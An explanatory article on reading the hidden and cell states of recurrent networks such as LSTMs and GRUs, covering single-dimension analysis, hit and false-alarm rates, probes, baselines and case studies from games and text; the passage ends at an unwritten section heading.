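# Reading the hidden and cell states of recurrent networks

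## What a recurrent network stores, and four claims about it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one time step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its *state*, from each step to the next. At each step the network receives only the current input and the previous state, so anything it retains about earlier inputs must be in the state. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good enough, but nobody assigns a meaning to any number in the state. Researchers who want to read the state have to work out after training which numbers change, what they stand for, and whether the outputs depend on them.

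People want this mostly for practical reasons. An engineer whose network steers a robot arm would like to check that the state registers whether the gripper is holding anything. The builder of a game-playing agent may want to know whether it keeps track of things a single screen does not show. In nonlinear system identification, engineers fit a model to the recorded inputs and outputs of a physical system. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) describes two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, as the most widely adopted in that field. One of the paper's test systems is a small drone. A fitted network may forecast the drone's behavior well, but engineers cannot learn from it how the drone flies unless someone can say what the state contains.

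### A ball without its velocity

Written as a function, a recurrent network takes two arguments and returns two results:

$$(\hat{y}_t, h_t) = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $h_t$ is the new state and $\hat{y}_t$ is the output. The weights, $\theta$, are the same at every step. Each number in $h_t$ is a *dimension* of the state; many papers call it a unit, a cell or a neuron.

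Suppose a ball rolls back and forth between walls at 0 and 10, moving 2 units per step. The network receives the positions 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6 in turn and has to predict the next position each time. The input 8 appears twice, followed by 10 the first time and 6 the second. A network without a state has to give the same answer both times. If the training loss is squared error and the two cases are equally common, its best answer is the average, 8, which is wrong in both cases.

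The missing fact is the velocity, which is +2 on the way out and −2 on the way back. The input at each step contains the position but not the velocity, so the network must store or infer the velocity. A variable like this, which is missing from the current input, is an *unobserved variable*. The bounce at 10, where the velocity changes abruptly, is an *event*.

Two dimensions are enough to solve the problem away from the walls. Let $a$ hold the last position and $b$ the velocity. When a new position $x_t$ arrives, the network computes $b_t = x_t - a_{t-1}$, sets $a_t = x_t$, and outputs $a_t + b_t$. If $a$ was 4 and the new input is 6, then $b$ becomes 2 and the prediction is 8. This fits the general definition of a state in dynamical systems theory. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) uses that definition, in which a state is the set of variables that, together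 with the present input, determine what happens next without the rest of the past.

Half of this small state is a copy of something in the input, which is normal. In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) point out that in most recurrent networks the input can affect the output only through the state. Observed and unobserved information therefore end up in the same vector. They tested networks, including their own GateL0RD, on a two-dimensional version of the ball. A simulator shot it across a pool table from a random place, in a random direction and at a random speed, and the networks received only its positions. The ball's velocity has two components, and a bounce off a side wall reverses one but largely preserves the other, so one can ask whether a network stores the two separately.

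### Partial observability

The ball is a case of *partial observability* because the observations reveal only part of what determines the future. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of configurations $s$ of the world (also called states in the literature), a set of actions $a$, and a reward. A transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that configuration $s'$ follows $s$ after action $a$, and an observation rule $O(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ in configuration $s$. For the ball, $s$ is the pair of position and velocity, $o$ is the position alone, and there are no actions.

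The best that any observer can do in a POMDP is to keep a *belief*, the probability of each configuration given everything observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out how Bayes' rule updates it. With a finite list of configurations the rule is

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

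After the single observation 4, the belief puts the ball at 4 and spreads its probability over every possible velocity. The sum then moves each candidate forward one step, so a velocity of +1 leads to 5, +2 leads to 6 and −2 leads to 2. When the next observation is 6, the factor $O(o' \mid s')$ is zero for every candidate except the one with velocity +2. Two positions are therefore enough to determine the velocity, at least far from the walls and with no noise.

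Like a recurrent network, this update computes a new value from the old value and the latest observation. A network might therefore learn something like it without being explicitly trained to. Lambrechts and colleagues trained an LSTM, a GRU and three other recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring, on maze and hiking tasks in which they could compute or approximate the true belief. They then estimated the mutual information between state and belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, it rose for variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that did not. This gives some reason to expect the state of a network that has to predict the ball to contain the ball's velocity, and less reason to expect it to contain, say, the ball's colour.

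An agent can work out a missing velocity from several recent screens or from a recurrent state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, discuss the video game Pong, where one screen shows the ball and the paddles but not how the ball is moving. The standard agent of the time received the last four screens at once, and with four screens they could not find a partially observable game among the 49 Atari games that earlier work had studied. They instead gave an LSTM one screen at a time and blanked each screen with probability one half. It still played well. Since one screen cannot show velocity, the state must have held the velocity or equivalent information. Good play does not show which numbers in the state held that information, or in what form.

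### The LSTM and the GRU

The simplest recurrent network computes $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of weights, and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. It computes every dimension afresh at every step, and it is hard to train when an output depends on an input from long before. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds *gates*. A gate is a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, one for each dimension, that sets how much of that dimension the network keeps, replaces or passes on. In a common form the equations are:

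$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
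\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension. The candidate and each gate have their own $W$, $U$ and $b$. The *cell state* $c_t$ is the memory and the *hidden state* $h_t$ is the output. The LSTM carries both to the next step, so its full state is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$.

Suppose one dimension of $c$ holds the ball's velocity, rescaled to ±0.2. Between bounces, a forget gate near 1 keeps the old value and an input gate near 0 blocks the candidate. Neither gate reaches 0 or 1 exactly, so a little always leaks. At a bounce, the forget gate drops towards 0 and erases the old velocity, while the input gate rises towards 1 and lets in the new one. The output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state at that step. The original LSTM had no forget gate (Greff, Srivastava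 and colleagues, 2015, *LSTM*). Without one, a cell can only add to its old value, so changing +0.2 to −0.2 requires adding exactly −0.4. The version that Greff and colleagues treat as standard also has peephole connections, which feed the cell state directly into the gates, but many studies leave these out.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014 and makes do with one vector:

$$\begin{aligned}
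z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{update gate}\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) && \text{reset gate}\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

The update gate $z$ blends the old velocity with the new candidate, keeping the old value when $z$ is near 0 and replacing it when $z$ is near 1. The reset gate acts earlier, on the candidate. When it is near 0, the network computes the candidate as if the sequence had just begun. Papers differ in how they define $z$. The equations above follow *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014). *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues,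 2014), which proposed the unit, multiplies the old state by $z$, so an update gate near 1 keeps the old state in that paper.

De Carli and colleagues count four differences between the GRU and the LSTM. The GRU uses a single gate for both writing and erasing, while the LSTM controls them independently, and only the GRU has a reset gate. The LSTM also passes its memory through $\tanh$ and scales it with the output gate before anything else receives it, and the GRU does neither. The output gate matters most for reading states. An LSTM can hold the velocity in its cell state while an output gate near 0 keeps it out of the hidden state, so a researcher who looks only at the hidden state at that moment will find almost no trace of it. A GRU's output is its state, so it can't store a value without also outputting it.

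### Four claims about the velocity

Suppose a researcher trains one of these networks on the ball's positions and reports that it "represents the velocity". That could mean any of the following.

- Some dimension *changes* when the velocity changes.
- The velocity is *decodable*. A probe, meaning a small model that the researcher trains afterwards without altering the network, predicts the velocity from the state better than suitable baselines do (a probe that receives only the current position, for instance).
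- The network *stores the velocity separately* from other variables. In the strong sense the velocity has dimensions of its own; in the weak sense it has a direction of its own, that is, a particular weighted sum of dimensions.
- The network *uses* the velocity. An intervention, in which the researcher edits the velocity in the state during a run, changes the predictions accordingly.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

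Suppose a state has two dimensions, the ball's current position and a flag that starts at 0 and flips between 0 and 1 at every bounce. The flag records only whether the number of bounces so far is odd or even. Someone could easily mislabel it "velocity", because on a plot it changes exactly when the velocity does. But if the ball starts at a random speed in a random direction, no probe can recover its speed or direction from the flag many bounces into a run.

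In the pool table example, suppose one dimension holds $v_x + v_y$ and another holds $v_x - v_y$, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the velocity components. Both components can be decoded exactly, since half the sum of the two dimensions is $v_x$ and half their difference is $v_y$. Each component has its own direction, but they are not separate in the strong sense, because a bounce that changes only $v_x$ changes both dimensions. A more tightly packed state fails even the weak sense. If both components were whole numbers from 0 to 9, a single dimension could hold $10v_x + v_y$, so that 37 means $v_x = 3$ and $v_y = 7$. A probe flexible enough to split the digits would always recover both components, but a single dimension cannot hold two separate directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information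 between the vector and the variable, which does not depend on how the vector arranges the information.

A state dimension can also record a variable exactly without affecting the network's predictions. For example, a network predicting the one-dimensional ball's position could have a state with three dimensions: the current position, the previous position, and the velocity. Its output could be twice the current position minus the previous one, which is the correct prediction away from the walls. If neither the output nor the next update uses the third dimension, a researcher can set it to any value without changing the predictions. The network still depends on the velocity through the difference between the two positions, so intervening on the third dimension tests only that dimension. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a small network that adds three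 integers $i$, $j$ and $k$. One internal value equals $i+j$, another equals $k$, and another equals $i+j+k$, but the output weights use only the full sum. A probe can read $i+j$ and $k$ without error even though neither value affects the answer.

This also happens in trained networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a trained model's internal activity into many features and compared the features a probe relied on with those the model's output was sensitive to. Removing the features on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features, or of features that only the probe relied on. Activations can also contain leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This seems especially likely in recurrent networks, since a gate can keep preserving a dimension after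 nothing depends on it. Earlier results are mixed. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews one study that concluded that probes can find features the model uses, and another that concluded that they do not always do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats a probe's success as a hypothesis that the model uses the information, to be confirmed by an intervention or some other method.

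The four claims also do not build on one another, because a network can use information without storing it separately or in a form that is easy to read. A network could predict the pool ball perfectly from the packed number 37, while a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, would recover almost nothing of $v_y$. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch in networks trained to count objects in images, by replacing internal vectors with vectors from other runs. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' locations flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from the vectors at the same locations with high accuracy, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the prediction.

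## Reading single dimensions: which ones change, and when

The claim that some dimension changes when the velocity does is the easiest of the four to check. The check requires only a trained network, a recorded run and a list of the time steps at which events happened. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on a sequence and save the full state at every time step. With an LSTM that means both the cell state and the hidden state.
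2. Subtract the state at the start of the recording from every later state. Every dimension then starts at 0, whatever its usual level, and its curve shows how far it has moved.
3. Plot each dimension against time.
4. Mark the events on the same time axis.
5. Choose a threshold and count the dimensions that moved by more than that.

Here is an invented example with three dimensions. The ball is already rolling towards the wall at position 10 when the recording starts, and it bounces at step 3.

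| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (bounce) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Dimension 1, minus its start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dimension 2, minus its start | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Dimension 3, minus its start | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.1, a dimension can count as "moved" if it changes enough from one step to the next, or if it gets far enough from its starting value. By the first measure, dimensions 1 and 2 both moved at the bounce, but dimension 1 changes by 0.2 at every step because it copies the position. This measure misses dimension 3, which never changes by more than 0.03 in a step. By the second measure, dimension 3 passes the threshold at step 4, although nothing happened then. A slow counter looks like this, and the pattern is obvious only in the plot.

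The threshold has to be above zero because gates leak, so practically every dimension of an LSTM or a GRU changes at practically every step. Allowing a delay of a step or so also helps. A network that has learned where the wall is can reverse its stored velocity as soon as the input is 10, but one that hasn't can do so only when the next input is 8.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two fractions turn the plot into a measurement:

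$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{events at which the dimension changed}}{\text{all events}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{other steps at which the dimension changed}}{\text{all other steps}}$$

Suppose the invented run lasts 40 steps and the ball reaches a wall every five steps, which makes 8 bounces and 32 other steps. Dimension 1 changes at all 40 steps, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. Dimension 2 changes at 7 of the bounces and 2 of the other steps, for a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. Dimension 3 never changes, so both its rates are 0%. A high hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that a dimension responds specifically to bounces, since a dimension that changes at every step also has one.

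Both rates fall as the threshold rises. To avoid depending on one threshold, a researcher can try them all and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen event step shows a larger change than a randomly chosen other step. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. AUC also works for a dimension's level, for example to test whether the level is higher when a gripper is holding an object.

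### Cells that follow quotes and brackets

Early readings of single dimensions relied mostly on visual inspection. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). For a given cell, they printed a passage and colored each character by the cell's value of $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. They then picked out by eye the cells whose color followed a recognizable pattern in the text.

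One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next newline, so it measures line length. This is a real example of the slow drift in dimension 3. Other cells turned on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if". Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. Whether the text is inside a quotation is an unobserved variable, like the ball's velocity. The letter "e" is the same input inside and outside a quotation, so the network's state must record whether a quotation is open in order to predict the closing mark.

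The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training carried error signals back through at most 100 characters, so no signal directly linked the closing mark to the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then also work on longer ones. They also counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, as expected of cells that hold a value for long stretches.

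Karpathy estimated that roughly 5% of cells can be read this way, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512. He could not interpret what a large portion of the rest were doing. His estimate rests on one person's judgment of colored text, with no fixed standard for what counts as readable, and could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

LSTMVis is an interactive tool that made the looking more systematic. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, drew every dimension as a line running above the text. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the tool selects the dimensions that stay at or above $\ell$ throughout the stretch:

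$$S = \{k : h_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the first and last time steps of the stretch, and $h_{t,k}$ is dimension $k$ at time $t$. The user can also require the dimensions to be below the threshold just before or just after the stretch. The tool then searches the whole dataset for other stretches with nearly the same dimensions on and lists the 50 best matches. If the user marks a quotation and all 50 matches are quotations, the matches give some evidence, from text the user did not choose, that these dimensions track quotations.

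Their proof of concept used an artificial language with a known hidden variable, the nesting depth. Its strings contain parentheses, nested at most four deep, and digits that must equal the current depth, so "4" can appear only inside four open parentheses. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells to predict the next symbol. In the plot, the cell states changed mostly at parentheses, where the depth changes. Marking the start of a stretch at depth four picked out several dimensions, and the passages that matched on those dimensions were other stretches at depth four, of various lengths.

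When the network reads a "4", the input gives the depth, so a dimension that is on at that moment might only reflect the input. An empty pair of parentheses is better evidence because it contains no digit, and the selected dimensions also covered one such pair. Strobelt and colleagues show the result in pictures and don't report hit rates or false-alarm rates.

A follow-up on parentheses avoided the problem of picking cells. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained LSTMs on strings of balanced parentheses without digits and found that a single hidden unit was enough. When there is only one cell, the count must be in it. LSTMs with three units, trained on strings of up to 50 characters, made no errors on strings of 52 to 100 characters in nine of ten training runs. However, none of the small networks learned the task when there were two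 kinds of bracket that had to close in the right order. That task requires remembering which kind of bracket opened at each level, which a count does not include, so finding a cell that tracks depth well does not prove that a network can match brackets.

In real text and biological sequences, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single dimension with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. Their language model still distinguished noun phrases from verb phrases, but by which dimensions were on together. Single dimensions were easier to interpret in an LSTM they trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. The researchers attribute the difference to the regular long-term structure of the music.

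### The Capture the Flag agent

A few years later, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind read single neurons in an agent that played a much richer game, Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018, published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams, of two players each during training, try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 agent steps, on a randomly generated map. Each agent receives the pixels from its own viewpoint and the game points, so it often can't see its teammate or the flags. Its recurrent state consists of the hidden states of two LSTMs, one that updates at every step and another that updates only every several steps. The agent also has an external memory module. A population of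 30 agents trained together for about 450,000 games.

To find out what the state contained, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They took the true answers from the game engine. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on held-out episodes. The regression turns a weighted sum of all the state's dimensions into a probability. The AUC for "both flags are stray" (both lie dropped away from their bases) was 91%, compared with 70% for a baseline agent trained by playing against itself.

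The regression uses every dimension at once, so the 91% does not show which dimensions hold the information. Like any probe result, it also needs comparisons, which are a separate subject. For single neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues used a different test, described in their supplement. They recorded 100 games against scripted opponents of medium skill and fitted a decision tree with one split, which predicts "yes" or "no" from whether one neuron is above or below a threshold. If this rule was right at more than 97% of the 450,000 steps, they called the neuron distinctly selective. They show four such neurons for their main agent and two for the self-play baseline.

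One neuron was active "if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag". After about 45,000 games, the agent's state already contained this information, but it was distributed over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron sharply distinguished whether the teammate had the flag. A search for single neurons at the earlier point would have found nothing, even though the state contained the information. So failing to find such a neuron is weak evidence that a network hasn't stored the information.

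The 97% bar permits errors at up to 3% of steps, or nine seconds of a five-minute game, so "if and only if" may slightly overstate the finding. More seriously, accuracy depends on how common the situation is. If the teammate held the flag only 2% of the time, a rule that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time and pass the bar without using any neuron. Reporting a hit rate and a false-alarm rate would remove this doubt, since the constant rule has a hit rate of zero. They also plot the neurons' activity separately for each game situation, which makes it unlikely that the neurons pass the bar only because the situation is rare.

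It is also unclear how much these neurons relied on memory. The game displays each player's flag status on the screen, so the current input may have contained part of the information they encoded. Jaderberg and colleagues computed which pixels most affected a related neuron that was active when an opponent held a flag. At first these pixels lay on the opponent carrying the flag, but once that opponent had lost it, they lay on the on-screen display. The one-split test does not distinguish a neuron that copies an icon from one that stores an event from ten seconds ago.

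I would not put much weight on the difference between four neurons and two, because the numbers are small and the agents differed in architecture, rewards and training method.

### How a single-dimension reading goes wrong

A search through many dimensions will find some matches by chance. Suppose a run of ten steps has two bounces, and a dimension changes at two steps picked at random. There are 45 ways to pick two steps out of ten, so the dimension matches both bounces exactly with probability 1/45. Among 512 such dimensions, about 11 would have a perfect hit rate and no false alarms, and a plot of one would look convincing even though the dimension is unrelated to the bounces. Searching for more variables produces more chance matches, because 512 dimensions and 200 features give 102,400 pairs to compare.

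The simplest protection is to choose the dimension and threshold on some runs and measure both rates on others. Each of the 11 dimensions that matched by luck has a 1/45 chance of matching again on a new run of the same kind, so most likely none will.

A second check is to shuffle the event times. The researcher leaves the recorded states unchanged, moves the events to random times, repeats the entire search and records the best score. Doing this a thousand times shows how good the best match tends to be when the states and events are unrelated. The whole search has to be repeated because the real result was also the best of many. However, our ball bounces every five steps, and random shuffling destroys that rhythm, so any dimension that happens to oscillate with the same period would seem to track the bounces. A safer check pairs the states from one run with the event times from another,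 in which the ball had a different starting point and speed.

Neither check helps when two variables change together. More runs from the same starting point will never separate the ball's direction from the flag that flips at every bounce. Starting some runs in the opposite direction will separate them, because each flag value is then paired with the other direction. It is harder to separate the ball's direction from the last wall it touched, because after the first bounce the two always agree unless something reverses the ball in the middle of the track. For the flag neurons, the obvious experiment is to hide the on-screen display.

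A neuron can also respond to a combination of conditions that no one thought to test. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted logical formulas to single neurons of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It reports one neuron that detects ground contact and another that is active when the craft is very high or moving fast sideways. In runs where the craft only drops straight down, the second neuron would look like an altitude detector.

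A page of striking cells selected for display shows that such cells exist, but not how likely a randomly chosen cell is to be readable. To find that out, researchers have to apply the same rule to every dimension and report how many pass.

Training starts from random weights, so the velocity may end up in dimension 17 of one network, in dimension 203 of another, and in no single dimension of a third. Researchers can still compare how many dimensions pass the test in each training run and how well the best one does. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why one run is not enough, although it looked at whole states rather than single dimensions. It compared two ways of combining an agent's last action with its recurrent state, addition and multiplication, and mapped the states so that similar ones lay close together. In one training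 run, the additive network grouped its states by the situation in the environment as well as by the action. In the run with median performance, it failed to separate the situations. The multiplicative network's map looked much the same in both runs.

### A Sokoban agent, channel by channel

A more recent paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), avoids several of these faults. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The network's three LSTM layers process the board as a grid. Each layer's hidden state consists of 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The same weights apply at every square, so a channel is like a single dimension with a copy on each square.

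They inspected all 96 channels. Twenty mark the squares where a box will move in a particular direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Eight give the agent's next action, and eight give the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. They found no label for the remaining 21. They could therefore read 78% of the channels, compared with Karpathy's 5%. Part of the difference probably comes from the network's design, because each channel forms a picture of the board, which is easier to recognize than a single number. The content also differs. Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, so these channels hold planned moves, whereas the quote cell held a fact that the input no longer showed.

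Taufeeque and colleagues made one change plot for cases where two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. They aligned many such cases so that the first crossing fell at time 0, then averaged the channels' activations. A "long-term" channel for the second direction was active well before time 0, while the corresponding "short-term" channel became active only after the first box had passed. Averaging over many cases makes a chance match in a single run much less of a concern.

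They also tested the labels by erasing, at each step, what a channel had carried over from the past and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 channels that they had labeled as parts of a path lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with 37 random path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. The labels therefore capture a real difference in what the channels do for the agent's play, although the other 37 matter a little.

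However, there is no sharp line between readable and unreadable channels. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's values from features of the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation with the true values was 66.4% for the box channels, 48.0% for the channels that combine directions, and 40.2% for the channels without a label. They treat these figures as lower bounds, because simple yes-or-no features miss much of how a channel's activity develops.

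They also repeated the reading on four more networks with different random starts. Inspecting each by hand would have been slow, so they labeled a channel automatically if it predicted some kind of future move with an AUC above 0.95. All five networks had about 27 channels for box moves and 7 for agent moves. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the hand labels. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly labeled channels, was 73.7%.

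## Decoding physical variables from the whole state

A probe combines every dimension of the state, so it can recover a variable such as a ball's velocity even if the network has spread it over 200 dimensions. A search through single neurons would have missed information that the Capture the Flag agent's state contained early in training.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

1. Run the trained network on many sequences. At each time step, save the state and the true value of the variable, which a simulator can supply even though the network never receives it.
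2. Divide the data by run, so that all the steps of a run go either into the fitting set or into the test set. Neighboring steps have nearly the same state and the same velocity, so a probe fitted on step 20 of a run would find step 21 too easy.
3. Fit the probe on the fitting set and leave the network's weights alone.
4. Predict the variable on the test runs and compute a score.
5. Repeat the fitting and scoring with something else in place of the state, to learn what score the state has to beat.

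The simplest probe is linear. For the ball's velocity $v_t$ and a state with $d$ dimensions, its prediction is

$$\hat{v}_t = b + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k h_{t,k}$$

The researcher chooses the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to make the squared error small, usually with a penalty on large weights. In the pool table state that holds $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$, weights of ½ and ½ recover $v_x$. For LSTMs, papers differ on whether the probe receives the hidden state, the cell state, both joined end to end, or their sum.

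The usual score for a number is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \hat{v}_t)^2}{\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. Suppose the true velocities at four test steps are +2, −2, +2 and −2, and the probe predicts +1.5, −1.5, +1.5 and −1.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the denominator is 16, so $R^2$ is 0.94. A probe that predicts +5, +1, +5 and +1 gets every change right but is always 3 too high, and its $R^2$ is −1.25. The correlation between prediction and truth is exactly 1 in both cases, because correlation ignores scale and offset. Some papers report one number and some the other, and the difference can be large.

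For a yes-or-no variable, the probe outputs a probability and the score is accuracy or AUC.

A weighted sum misses information that the network stores in a more tangled form. A small nonlinear probe adds one hidden layer:

$$\hat{v}_t = b_2 + u^\top \max(0,\; W h_t + b_1)$$

Here $W$, $b_1$, $u$ and $b_2$ are the probe's weights, and the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) fitted both kinds of probe to a non-recurrent model that generates highway maneuvers. The linear probe predicted the duration of a maneuver's last phase with an $R^2$ of 0.11, and the nonlinear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.66. The two were almost equal for the car's starting speed, at 0.94 and 0.98.

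### What the score has to beat

An $R^2$ of 0.9 means little until we know what a probe could achieve without the trained state. Four comparisons are useful.

One baseline is a probe on the current input alone. Suppose someone always shoots the ball from the left wall and friction slows it as it rolls right. Its position alone then predicts its velocity quite well, so a probe for velocity would get a high $R^2$ even if the state merely copies the position and has no memory.

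Another baseline is a probe on the last few inputs. Away from the walls, the velocity is the difference between the last two positions, so a linear probe on those two numbers reaches an $R^2$ of 1. If a probe on the state also reaches 1, we can't tell whether the network computed the velocity or kept the two raw positions. The comparison is more informative for older facts. If a quotation opened 200 characters ago, a probe on the last ten characters can't detect it, and a probe on the state succeeds only if the state has kept that information.

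The third comparison is an untrained network of the same size. Its random weights still mix each input into the state, where traces of it last for several steps, and a linear probe can often extract a difference of positions from those traces. Training therefore explains only how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one.

Finally, the researcher can pair the states from one run with the true values from another, as for single dimensions, and fit the probe again. A probe with 512 weights can fit 300 examples perfectly whatever the values are, so its score on the fitting set doesn't show whether the states encode the variable. On the test set, the score should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the runs are so alike that one run's values are nearly right for another.

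These comparisons don't fully rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computes the variable. For example, the time until the next bounce for a ball rolling right is $(10 - x)/v$. A network that predicts the next position needs $x$ and $v$ but never has to compute this quotient. A nonlinear probe with enough hidden units can learn the division and predict the time almost perfectly, even if the network doesn't compute it. Shuffling the labels won't expose the problem, because the state does contain the information the probe needs.

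A flexible probe can also memorize. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in probes of language models. Their *control task* gives every word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appears. No network can have learned these labels, so a probe can score well only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang subtract the control task score from the real task score. A probe that scores high on both shows little about the network. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, cite this work in choosing a linear probe, arguing that a more complex one is more likely to give false positives.

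Still, even a powerful probe can't extract information that the state doesn't contain. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents with LSTM states to explore a simulated room and rewarded them for visiting each object. The probe, a second LSTM, started from the agent's state at the end of a 900-step episode and had to give a one-word answer to a question such as "What shape is the green object?" As a baseline, they used an agent that received blank images, so the probe could rely only on the question and on regularities in how the rooms were built.

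On questions about shape, the baseline and the ordinary LSTM agent both scored 4%, although the agent had visited every object. Making the probe deeper did not help. The agent's reward depended on reaching objects, not on their shapes, so its low score fits the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that a state gains information about the variables that matter to the task. Another agent, SimCore, also had to predict future images pixel by pixel, and the probe answered 72% of the shape questions correctly from its state. A deeper probe did help in this case, up to 12 layers. The type of prediction made a difference, as a third agent that had to tell real future frames from frames of other episodes scored only 6%.

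Scores on some of the other questions can only be interpreted against the baseline. On whether two counts are equal, the SimCore agent scored 73%, but the blank-image baseline scored 70%, so this result is less impressive than the agent's 72% on shapes.

### The size of a cube in a robot hand

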